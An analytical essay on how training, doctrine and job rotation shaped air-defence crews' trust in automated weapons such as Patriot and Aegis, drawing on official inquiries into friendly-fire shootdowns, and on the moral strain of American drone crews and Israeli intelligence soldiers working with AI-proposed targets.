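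## Patriot and Aegis crews: how training and job rotation shape trust in automation

Air-defence crews have worked with automated weapons for longer than most other operators. The US Army fielded its Patriot missile system in January 1984, and by 1988 the US Navy was using Aegis, which does a similar job on warships, in combat. Neither relied on the machine learning in today's targeting software, but their crews had much the same task as AI operators have now. They had to decide within minutes or seconds whether a computer's picture of the world was right. Crews of both systems have shot down aircraft that posed no threat to them, and official inquiries have published much of what those crews saw and did.

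### From radar track to missile launch

A radar detects an object and follows it as a *track*, a symbol on a screen with a position, speed, height and course. The crew or the computer then has to decide what the object is. That decision depends heavily on *identification friend or foe* (IFF), in which the battery or ship sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically answers. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence of an enemy aircraft or missile, because a friendly jet with a broken transponder won't answer either.

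Patriot and Aegis crews have similar choices after that. The comparison below draws on *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

| Step | Patriot | Aegis | What the crew can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the track | By hand, or automatically from speed, location, IFF and electronic emissions | By hand, or with separate automatic rules for IFF challenges, for labelling tracks and for removing false ones | Give the track a label or question the computer's label |
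| Engage with approval | Semi-automatic mode ranks the threats and waits | "Auto SM" flags the threats and waits | Fire or hold fire |
| Engage without approval | Automatic mode fires at tracks that meet set criteria | "Auto-Special" does the same | Halt the engagement |

In semi-automatic mode, nothing happens if the crew hesitates. In automatic mode, the missile leaves unless someone stops it in time.

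John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence the computer's reasoning. An engineer at the manufacturer told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many friendly aircraft and tracks are much more likely to be misidentified.

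### What the Army and the Navy taught their crews

The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode. This instruction changed after the 1991 Gulf War, during which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew too fast for a person to manage each step. Hawley recalls that the Army came home "very full of itself" about Patriot. By 2002, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

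The Navy organised its crews around human judgment. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned crews that the IFF equipment might well be faulty.

The same manual shows that distrust of a machine does not necessarily protect people, because a sailor who followed the manual could doubt his equipment and still fire at a friend. The manual advised crews who got no correct IFF reply to send aircraft to look at the contact. If there was no time for that, they had to assume that the contact was an enemy.

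Two services used such similar technology so differently that Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude an organisation can build automation bias into its doctrine and training. Their evidence is limited to manuals, inquiries and a handful of accidents. The services also had different missions, so it is unclear how much of the difference in outcomes came from training.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles. Its computer labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming directly at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen instantly.

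*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. The Patriot software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

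The inquiry also criticised the training, although it found the crew fully trained. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command's investigators blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's transponder. But they agreed with the British that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, which is what they had been trained to do.

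### The F/A-18 over Iraq

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the Patriot computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could choose a target but not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April 2003, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who supervised several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own radar seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 flying back to its carrier, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

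The new safeguard depended on the director remembering the state of every launcher and computer during an apparent attack. It left the final decision to him, but he gave his approval without realising it.

Official accounts of this case are less clear. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command's published summary said two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but gave no further detail. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this was hindsight. In his view, the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do, and those who fired at the false track never knew a jet was there.

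### Why a reliable system still gave misleading warnings

A Pentagon advisory committee, the Defense Science Board (2005), judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and certainly or probably destroyed every one. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

These numbers explain how trust in a good system can go wrong. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would be right about 99.99 per cent of friendly flights, but it would still produce about four false warnings:

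41,000 × 1/10,000 ≈ 4

With nine real missiles, there would be 13 warnings, and four of them, nearly a third, would be for friendly aircraft. The actual record was not far off, since two of the 11 Patriot engagements brought down friendly jets. An instructor could therefore truthfully tell a crew that Patriot almost never mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, and the crew could wrongly conclude that a missile warning is almost never caused by one.

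The board found that the largely automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control. It also blamed IFF equipment that had already performed badly in exercises, and poor communications that left a battery "very much alone". An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) went further and recommended running the system manually.

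### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an Iranian F-14 and shot it down with missiles, killing 290 people.

The main official record is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). It traces the misidentification of the airliner to an IFF signal of a type that Iranian F-14s were using and the airliner was not sending. The sailor at the IFF console had kept his equipment pointed at the airfield as the airliner flew on, so he may have picked up another aircraft. He announced an F-14. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room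 questioned the label.

The aircraft did not answer radio warnings and kept coming towards the ship. When it was between 15 and 12 nautical miles away, a sailor reported that it was descending. Three others agreed with him, though perhaps not independently. The airliner was actually climbing, and Aegis had recorded its altitude correctly. Between 20 and 30 seconds after the first report, the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. He had known of the possible threat for less than five minutes.

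Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew failed to recognise it. The official record does not support the claim that Aegis made this identification. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another. He wrote that the sensors gave no clear sign that the contact was not an F-14. The crew therefore had no correct identification from Aegis to reject, though they did have a correct altitude, and under great stress they passed on the opposite of what it showed. Calling this algorithm aversion would be misleading, since there's no evidence that anyone read the correct altitude and decided not to believe it.

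Crowe concluded that the errors probably made no difference. He reasoned that without the F-14 label, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would still have had to protect his ship. That argument puts much of the responsibility on the rule that an unidentified aircraft counts as an enemy. But Crowe wasn't a detached judge, because he had first told the public that the aircraft was diving, was flying at more than 500 miles an hour and was outside its usual air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the investigation contradicted all three claims.

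Design also contributed. The large screen in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and Crowe recommended looking into a way to add this. Ding (2024) argues that software choices by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to the risk in both the Vincennes case and the Patriot shootings. He does not deny human error, but his argument implies a limit to what training or rotation can achieve, because a crew that has learned to doubt a label may still lack a quick way to check it.

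### An Aegis crew repeats the Patriot mistake

On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 as it came in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken it for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, Yemeni rebels who had been attacking the carrier's group that night. The two aviators ejected in time. A second missile from the cruiser passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18.

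TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on duty did not know it was not working. The Gettysburg had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defence it was supposed to direct. The investigators criticised a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up firmly when they think someone is making a mistake.

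In 1988 the Pentagon cleared the captain of the Vincennes. This time the investigators called the commanding officer's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", and the Navy replaced him soon afterwards. They also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain his understanding of it.

The Navy had long taught its crews to check the machine, but it made much the same error as the Patriot crews after a similar breakdown in identification and communications. The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and has begun 15 training initiatives.

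### Which norms would have helped

A civilian's reluctance to kill is unlikely to have saved the Tornado or either F/A-18, because the crews believed they were protecting people by firing at unmanned missiles. Even a pacifist who believed the symbol on the screen would have had little reason to hold fire. On the Vincennes, Rogers believed there were people in the approaching aircraft, but he also thought they might be about to attack his ship, and most civilians accept killing in self-defence.

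The norms that could have helped are professional norms in Huntington's sense. A good air-defence operator stays alert through hours in which nothing happens, checks a label against a second source and speaks up when a superior may be wrong. She can do this whatever she thinks about war.

Someone used to arguing with her boss in civilian life may still find it easier to interrupt a captain. But an interruption is more persuasive when it comes with a reason. A captain can do little with "it could be an airliner," but he can check "that IFF reading may have come from the airfield," which only a sailor who knows the equipment could say.

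Professional norms can also conflict. Before the Vincennes reached the Gulf, the Navy had revised its rules of engagement because an Iraqi jet hit the USS Stark in 1987. Commanders learned that they did not have to wait to be shot at and that they had an unambiguous duty to protect their crews. A watch team that took this duty seriously had professional reasons both to fire early and to check first.

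### Drill and expertise

In 2004 the general who ran the Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that the Army had prepared its crews for the wrong job. Their job was to watch an automated system and step in at the right moment, which people are very poor at and which differs from operating a system by hand.

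Before 2003, Hawley writes, training aimed mainly at certifying crews for duty, and crews succeeded by performing "rote drills" correctly. In such a drill, a missile symbol might appear, the operator would run through the steps and fire, and the instructor would check that he had left nothing out. A soldier could pass every time without seeing a symbol that was wrong. Hawley says such training leaves operators as brittle as the algorithms they supervise, because both fail in unusual cases.

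He wants trainees to practice on hard cases so that they learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it more closely. One exercise could present a missile track that is really a friendly jet with a dead transponder. The next could present a real missile that looks like a jet, so that trainees can't pass just by refusing to fire. In his view, automation makes this expertise more necessary, because operators need to understand how the software reaches its conclusions to notice its errors. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if a person has to approve each shot.

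After 2003, the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong, added oversight to the chain of decisions, put incidents like those of the war into its courses and showed trainees how to question the computer's labels. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not substantially longer. Crews still made the same kinds of mistake when operational tests departed from the planned scenario.

His account is one insider's testimony, and he had a stake in being proved right because he had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board, which did not share that stake, also criticised the training or its emphasis on trust.

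However, experience does not always make people more critical of a machine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes a study of mammogram readings in which inexperienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation. But it also cites a 1998 study by Mosier and others in which experienced pilots made more omission errors, missing problems that the automation had not pointed out. Hawley himself warns that a long run of success leads to complacency.

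### What frequent changes of post do to a crew

Hawley writes that routine Army personnel practices keep Patriot operators from staying in hands-on air-battle posts long enough to become truly proficient. He gives no figures for how long they stay or would need to stay. These operators rotate between military posts, unlike Ukraine's mobilised drone operators, who come from civilian life.

Frequent rotation has some advantages. Bode's work on air defence suggests that crews who repeatedly give approval could come to see it as normal. If so, a newcomer may ask about things the others have stopped noticing. She also has fewer friendships to protect if she needs to report a bad decision. But she knows the least about the equipment, so she may sense that something is odd about a track and be unable to explain why in the minute available.

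Patriot's history suggests that rotating crews does little to protect against overtrust in automation when a whole branch of the army shares it. Trust in the automatic mode came from official doctrine, training and pride in the 1991 war, so a replacement from another battery would probably have arrived with the same belief. Frequent moves would then have made each crew lose the lessons of its own near misses without removing what everyone had learned in training. This is an inference from one case, since nobody compared batteries with high and low turnover.

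The Gettysburg spent seven of 45 days with its group. This supports the same conclusion, though it concerns the ship's time with the group rather than the length of a sailor's posting. The investigators treated the separation as a cause of the mistake because the ship and the group had had too little practice working together.

### Longer postings with outside review

An army could keep operators in post longer so that they gain experience, and have people outside the unit review their decisions for habits the crew no longer notices. These reviewers could replay recorded engagements, insert false tracks into exercises without warning, and ask crews why they accepted the system's label for a track.

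Longer postings alone would not give operators the necessary experience. In 2003 the coalition had up to 62 Patriot fire units and made 11 engagements, or about one for every six units. Many operators could have served through the whole war without seeing their battery fire at all, let alone at a friendly aircraft. They would have had to encounter false tracks in simulators, and Hawley cautions that extreme situations are hard to simulate.

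The nearest evidence in favour comes from what Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier deck crews. Their members stay wary even when things go well and catch small errors before they grow. Hawley thinks Patriot units fall short of this standard. He adds that several high-reliability organisations had to build distinct subcultures, which often put them at odds with their larger institutions. The habit of doubting a machine may therefore depend on a close-knit group with its own standards, which may trouble anyone who worries about closed military groups. The group would then need outside review to check that it still doubts the right things.

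Outside review has had discouraging results so far. After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made friendly aircraft safer, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, and Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Reviewers who work before or after an engagement don't cause this delay, but they are easy to ignore. Exercises had exposed the weakness of IFF long before the war, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. To have any effect, reviewers would probably need the power to keep a crew or a faulty system off duty.

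The Gettysburg case is slight evidence that someone outside the crew can notice what the crew has missed. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the carrier group's first sign that something was seriously wrong came when its military lawyer saw friendly markings on a track that others had labelled a missile. A radio call of "Stop shooting at us" followed. Word of a possible mistake spread over the next few minutes, but nobody gave any orders.

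No army appears to have published a trial of longer postings combined with outside review. Such a trial would be fairly practical. An army could extend postings in some batteries, leave the others unchanged, and give all of them the same surprise exercises. Examiners would have to count both the friendly aircraft shot down and the missiles that got through, because a crew that had only learned to hesitate would also shoot down fewer friendly aircraft.

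## American drone crews who go home to civilian life each day

Most of the American airmen who fly the armed Predator and Reaper drones work on bases in the United States. They watch people in countries such as Afghanistan, sometimes kill them, and drive home to their families at the end of the shift. Air-defence crews, by contrast, usually live with their units, near the aircraft they may have to shoot at.

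These crews are a useful test of whether contact with civilians preserves civilian norms. Most are full-time airmen who train and take orders like any others, but they sleep at home, shop at the supermarket and hear what their neighbours think of the war. They hardly live in what Goffman called a total institution. If Janowitz was right that ties to society help keep a force restrained, those ties should help restrain these crews. The test is imperfect because nobody randomly assigned crews to live at home or deploy abroad.

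### The people behind one patrol

The pilot, an officer, flies the drone and fires its missiles. An enlisted sensor operator controls the cameras, and a mission intelligence coordinator passes information between the crew and analysts elsewhere. A separate team near the war zone launches the drone, hands control to the crew by satellite link and later lands it.

Rauch and Ansari, in *Waging War from Remote Cubicles*, cite an estimate that one round-the-clock operation takes 210 people. About 60 of them work near the war zone, and the rest include 14 pilots, 14 sensor operators, 56 intelligence analysts and several lawyers. Fighter pilots often had approval to strike before they took off, but lawyers may advise a drone crew about civilian deaths until just before it fires. A crew member with doubts is therefore one of many people with a say in the strike.

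The drones in these studies are older technology than AI targeting software. In the missions that Rauch and Ansari describe, people watched the video and judged the age, sex and threat of everyone in it. An operator who is asked to approve a target suggested by software may see much less of that person, so the findings may not apply to such operators.

### What 43 people wrote in private

Madeleine Rauch and Shahzad Ansari obtained the personal diaries of 43 current and former members of the drone programme, including pilots, sensor operators, technicians and support staff. The diarists wrote for their own reasons, over periods of six months to 12 years, and the Air Force had no access to the diaries. The researchers also interviewed all 43 and visited a base. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *‘Cubicle’ warriors* (2021), the diaries helped the researchers get past a macho culture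 in which people rarely express their feelings.

The 43 participants are not a representative sample. Rauch and Ansari found them through referrals from colleagues, and people who write about their work for years may be more troubled by it than people who don't.

Many of the conflicts came from watching the same people for a long time. One diarist had watched a family celebrate a son's wedding and later bury several cousins killed in a strike. Another thought the Afghans on his screen could have been living in the rural Midwest. Crews also took pride in the work, especially when they rescued American soldiers under attack. Some felt conflicted and proud at the same time. One pilot described great joy at the thought that he might be doing good when he released a missile, and great horror if the crew had got it wrong.

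Several diarists judged the strikes by standards that seem to come from civilian life. One asked himself whether he could accept killing a man who had no chance of a fair trial. Another wondered how anyone knew that the load under a sheet in a truck was a bomb and not the harvest. A third was ashamed that, as he put it, the programme counted any male over 12 as a combatant. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, but they don't require a trial before an attack on an enemy fighter. The first diarist's concern about a trial therefore probably came from civilian life, and it is the best evidence in the diaries that civilian norms can last through this kind of service.

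Crews also heard criticism of the strikes in civilian life. One operator said he had learned from television that drone attacks might violate other states' sovereignty. Defenders of the citizen-soldier hope for this kind of influence, but secrecy limits it. Much of the work is classified, so an operator who hears the public argument about drones may still be unable to tell his wife what he did that day.

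Rauch and Ansari sorted the diarists by how they coped, and counted how many in each group eventually left the service.

| Way of coping | People | Later left |
|---|---|---|
| Fell back on duty and the chain of command | 20 | 4 |
| Found a new purpose, such as making the world safer | 17 | 4 |
| Treated the work as just a job | 7 | 6 |

The groups add up to 44, one more than the number of diarists, so either a count is wrong or someone is in two groups.

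Most of those who treated the work as just a job were newcomers from non-military families, some of whom the programme had recruited at gaming conventions. Nearly all of them left, compared with about a fifth of the others. They had less invested in a military career, which made leaving easier, but several also wrote that the money was not worth watching people die. Losing such people makes a force more military in outlook even if nobody who stays changes their mind. The Belgian academy that lost its cadets with the strongest sense of agency may have had a similar problem.

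The people in the largest group also went home every night, and they settled their doubts by deferring to their superiors. One wrote that after months of struggle he had decided "it's not my job to question authority or motives". He may have kept all his civilian beliefs, but he chose not to act on them at work.

Some operators who found a new purpose became harsher. One accepted the accidental death of anyone near an insurgent, and asked whether people would choose to spend time with a drug dealer or a murderer. Under the laws of war, a bystander does not lose his protection because of the company he keeps, so the operator's military rules were more humane than his private reasoning.

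### How common distress is

*Moral injury* is lasting psychological harm from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. The diaries contain many descriptions that fit this definition. The Air Force's large surveys instead measured general distress, such as anger, poor sleep and trouble concentrating, and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which include disturbing memories, avoidance and constant alertness after a traumatic event.

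*Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) reports a 2012 survey of 1,094 Predator and Reaper crew members. About 11 per cent reported high distress, down from about 20 per cent of 670 crew members in 2010. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) covers 1,084 crew members, apparently from the same survey, since both papers report a 49 per cent response rate and 17 people with high PTSD scores.

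| Group | Share with PTSD symptoms | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-combatant airmen on the same bases, 2010 | 2% | High total score |
| Drone crews, 2010 | 5% | High total score |
| Drone crews, 2012 | 1.6% | High total score |
| Drone crews, 2014 paper | 4.3% | Pattern of symptoms that a diagnosis requires |
| Personnel back from deployment | 10–18% | Varies between studies |

The figures of 1.6 and 4.3 per cent differ because the papers set different thresholds. The higher figure counts all 47 people who had the pattern of symptoms that a diagnosis requires, while the lower one excludes 30 of them whose total symptom scores fell below a cutoff. On either measure, the share of drone crews reporting these symptoms was lower than most estimates for troops who had been to war.

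Medical records show a still lower rate of PTSD. Otto and Webber, whose study Chappelle and Goodman's team cite, found that doctors had diagnosed and treated it in fewer than 1 per cent of drone operators. They also found mental health problems about as common among drone operators as among pilots who had deployed with manned aircraft. Those pilots did not go home each night, so the comparison gives no sign that daily family life does crews much good or harm. But the records miss anyone who avoids the doctor, and airmen have a reason to do so because they may lose their flying duties if they admit to a mental illness.

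The review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* claims that PTSD is as common among drone operators as among some combat troops. It cites a rate of 8.2 per cent within 24 months among US Army drone operators. Published estimates for troops back from combat range from about 4 to 18 per cent, so the claim holds only for some comparisons.

Burnout is more common than PTSD. WRVO's *High Levels Of 'Burnout' In U.S. Drone Pilots* (2011) reported that almost 30 per cent of the drone pilots in a Pentagon study had burnout. In an earlier survey of 296 crew members, Ouma and others found that between 14 and 26 per cent were highly exhausted, and between 7 and 17 per cent were highly cynical about whether their work mattered.

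None of this is good evidence of a troubled conscience. In 2010 and 2012, crews blamed their stress on staff shortages, long hours and rotating shifts, and nobody named combat as a top source. A survey covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine found that high stress was about as common among sensor operators on the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that carries no weapons, as among crews of the armed Predator and Reaper. It affected 48 per cent of the Global Hawk sensor operators, 46 per cent of Predator and Reaper pilots and 41 per cent of Predator and Reaper sensor operators.

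A later study, *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), is more relevant to norms. It covers 715 crew members who had all witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time. Of these, 6.15 per cent met the criteria for PTSD, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019). Crew members were more likely to meet the criteria if they had seen more incidents in which bystanders died, and if they felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death.

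That is what one would expect if crews still believed killing bystanders was wrong. It is not proof, since seeing a bystander die could be traumatic whatever the viewer's morals, and PTSD itself may make people blame themselves more. The belief could also be a norm of restraint crews learned in the Air Force.

The surveys may still have missed a good deal of moral injury. None of the 17 questions on the PTSD checklist that the Air Force used in 2010 and 2012 is about guilt or shame. SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare* reports that the American defence authorisation act for 2026 orders a new study of moral injury, as well as PTSD, depression and burnout, among drone personnel.

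A few former crew members, such as the sensor operator Brandon Bryant, have publicly condemned drone strikes. Their accounts show that some people left the programme with strong moral objections, but not how many. The 2012 response rate implies that there were about 2,200 Predator and Reaper crew members at the time, and those who were content with their work had little reason to speak publicly. While analysing the diaries, Rauch and Ansari read books that drew on whistleblowers' stories, so their study is not wholly independent of the public accounts.

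### Shifts, postings and the drive home

Rauch and Ansari describe crews working at least eight hours a day for six days, then taking three days off. In the Air Force surveys, crews complained of 12-hour shifts and of moving between day, evening and night work, often every 30 days. Even among those who did not meet the criteria for PTSD, about a third had trouble sleeping.

Chappelle and colleagues found that high distress was about twice as likely among people who worked more than 50 hours a week, and among those who had been in their current duties for more than two years. They report a similar result for evening and night shifts, but they seem to have mislabelled it, and it probably concerns shift work in general. They count 893 people on these shifts, which is close to the other paper's total for all schedules except the standard working day. That total includes some 350 people who worked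 day shifts.

The Air Force tried to reduce the strain after 2010. It placed psychologists with high security clearances in drone units so that crews could talk about classified missions, and some commanders made shifts more predictable. Distress then fell from about 20 to 11 per cent, and the researchers think these changes may have helped.

The figures also changed for reasons that have nothing to do with psychologists. Researchers handed out the 2010 questionnaire in person, while crews answered the 2012 version online. The crews were also newer to their posts. In 2010, 64 per cent had served there for more than two years, and by 2012 only 42 per cent had. If longer-serving crew members were twice as likely to be distressed in both years, the change in their numbers alone would have lowered the rate to about 17 per cent:

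20 × (0.58 + 0.42 × 2) / (0.36 + 0.64 × 2) ≈ 17

Turnover can therefore explain only a small part of the fall. The rest could be due to the Air Force's changes, the new way of asking the questions, or differences in who chose to answer.

These results might persuade an army to move drone crews to other posts after two years. Its crews would then have less experience, which was Hawley's complaint about the Patriot force. It is also uncertain whether civilians would be safer, because nobody measured whether crews made worse decisions in their third year. A rested operator may look more carefully at the screen, or may only find the killing easier to live with.

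Crews have little time to separate war from home. Earlier tours abroad ended with a long break, but a drone operator may have only a 20-minute drive. Some diarists valued going home each day because they could attend school recitals or save a marriage. Others brought their anger and guilt home. One operator touched a figurine of a dead friend at the end of each shift to remind himself why he did the work. The ritual tied him to his comrades just before he rejoined his family.

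Worries from outside work can also add to stress on the job. *Pandemic concerns, occupational stressors, burnout, and psychological distress* (2025) tests a model in which drone personnel's worries about COVID-19 added to their stress at work, and then to burnout and distress. None of these studies compared crews who had time to unwind before going home with crews who did not, so the value of such a break is unknown.

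### Whether remote war leaves room for courage and mercy

Fighting from a home base might also weaken the norms that crews are supposed to learn from the military. Sparrow (2013) argues in *War without virtue?* that armed forces teach a "warrior code" of virtues such as courage, loyalty, honour and mercy. He treats a virtue as a character trait that people maintain through practice. Someone who never gets to practise it is unlikely to develop it, even if they behave well on a particular day.

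American drone crews get no practice in physical courage because the enemy cannot reach them. Ukraine's mobilised drone operators, by contrast, often work close to the front. The American crews can work hard for their comrades but cannot risk their lives for them, which Sparrow thinks leaves little room for a soldier's loyalty. Soldiers' sense of honour also depends partly on the respect of their enemies and of the people they fight among, and drone crews never meet either.

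Mercy is the virtue most relevant to restraint. Sparrow defines it as sparing someone out of compassion when one would be justified in killing him. He thinks drone crews have few chances to show it because distant commanders and committees make many of the decisions. He also doubts that a camera can convey enough of a person's life to make real compassion possible. An operator who watches terrified people and can do nothing for them may instead become callous.

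Sparrow cares about courage partly because it limits war. If fighting requires people to risk their lives, they will tend to do it only for causes they think are worth the risk. He also expects most wars will still need soldiers on the ground, and fears that forces accustomed to killing from a safe distance may lack the virtues those soldiers need.

Sparrow questions whether deciding to kill by drone takes special moral courage, the willingness to do right despite the personal cost. He argues that surgeons and ambulance drivers also make life-and-death decisions, and that killing by drone would take special moral courage only if crews were typically reluctant to do it and feared what it would do to them. In 2013 he found the evidence ambiguous, with some reports of PTSD and others of pilots who were eager to fire. He accepts that refusing an illegal order takes moral courage, but expects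 drone crews to need it less often because the system records what everyone does, which should make commanders careful, and because crews who are in no danger can think more calmly.

The diaries are the best evidence against Sparrow's view, because they contain some of what he found lacking. Their writers dreaded mistakes, grieved for strangers and were reminded of their own neighbours by the people on the screen. At least some of them evidently felt compassion for people they watched through a camera. Sparrow's doubts about compassion therefore look too strong, although the diaries do not show that reluctance is typical.

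His answer about illegal orders also leaves out the more common case of an order that is probably lawful but depends on a doubtful identification. A sensor operator who thinks a "man" on the screen is a 12-year-old boy may have to contradict analysts, a pilot and a commander at once. This takes moral rather than physical courage, and the recording will show if she is wrong.

Another reply is that protecting one's own soldiers matters more than giving them a chance to be brave. Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that armed forces have a duty to use drones for this reason. Sparrow accepts that commanders must protect their troops, and he does not claim to have shown that drone warfare is wrong. He concedes that soldiers and civilians might happily give up the martial virtues for weapons that kill fewer of them. But warrior codes have helped restrain young men with terrible weapons, and he wants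 to be sure that whatever replaces the codes will do it just as well.

The loss of physical courage seems the least of these worries for an operator's restraint at a screen. Sparrow notes that fear leads soldiers to break the laws of war, so an operator's safety may even help with restraint. The threat to mercy is more serious, and AI could increase it. The diarists came to know people by watching them for weeks. If software does the watching and passes on only a name and a score, an operator has much less to feel compassion about.

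### Whether conscience changed a strike

In February 2010 a drone crew followed three vehicles for hours in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. American forces then fired on the vehicles, killing 23 civilians and injuring 12, according to the official report that Rauch and Ansari cite. Before the strike, the sensor operator had remarked, "more dudes, more chances". Afterward, the crew saw children and what seemed to be women in bright clothing, and the sensor operator said, "I personally wouldn't be comfortable shooting at these people."

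Before the missiles hit, he presumably held the same view about shooting women and children, but it did not protect them because he thought he was looking at fighting men. His reluctance might have discouraged a further attack on the survivors, but Rauch and Ansari do not report that anyone proposed one.

The crew had kept their civilian norms, but these became useful only once the picture was clear. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly jets had a similar difficulty. To tell a farmer from a fighter, an operator needs practice in judging uncertain pictures and a commander who will wait while she looks again. Going home to a family each night does not help her do this.

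Distress is weak evidence that civilian norms survive, since so much of it comes from night shifts and long hours. The link between distress and bystanders' deaths is better evidence, and the diarists' wish for fair trials is better still, though it comes from only a few people. It is harder to say whether going home each day kept those norms alive, because soldiers who deploy abroad can also feel guilt about civilian deaths. A study could settle this by comparing crews who fly from home with crews who fly the same missions from bases abroad, and asking about their moral beliefs as well as their health.

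None of these studies documents a strike that a crew member's civilian norms prevented. Such cases may exist, since a health survey would not record an operator persuading a commander to wait. But most of the people in the diary study dealt with their doubts after the event, by obeying, finding a new justification or leaving. One former operator hoped that his resignation would mean slightly fewer killings until the Air Force recruited someone more naive to replace him.

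## Israeli conscripts and reservists who work with AI-generated targets

In the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence soldiers used software to propose people and buildings for the air force to bomb. Israel fills its army mainly by conscription, so many of these soldiers have recently been at school or in civilian jobs. They do much of their work at desks, as American drone crews do. But American crews go home to a country that the people on their screens cannot attack, while the Israeli soldiers are a short drive from Gaza. One Israeli officer recalled that everyone around him had lost people in the 7 October attack.

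### From school to Unit 8200, and back from a civilian job

Unit 8200 intercepts phone calls, messages and other signals for Israeli military intelligence. It uses tests and interviews to find school students who are good at languages, mathematics or computing. Recruits enlist at 18. According to Levy's *Military–Society Relations*, terms of service settled in the 1970s at three years for men and two for women, although Israel has since changed the men's term. A minority stay on as career soldiers. The rest leave for university or work and join the reserves, which Levy says call them back for several weeks a year.

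These soldiers are unrepresentative of young Israelis because the army exempts or makes special arrangements for Arab citizens, ultra-Orthodox Jews and religious women, and Unit 8200 takes some of the most able of those who remain. The army learns little from the unit's ability tests about how a recruit will weigh a stranger's life.

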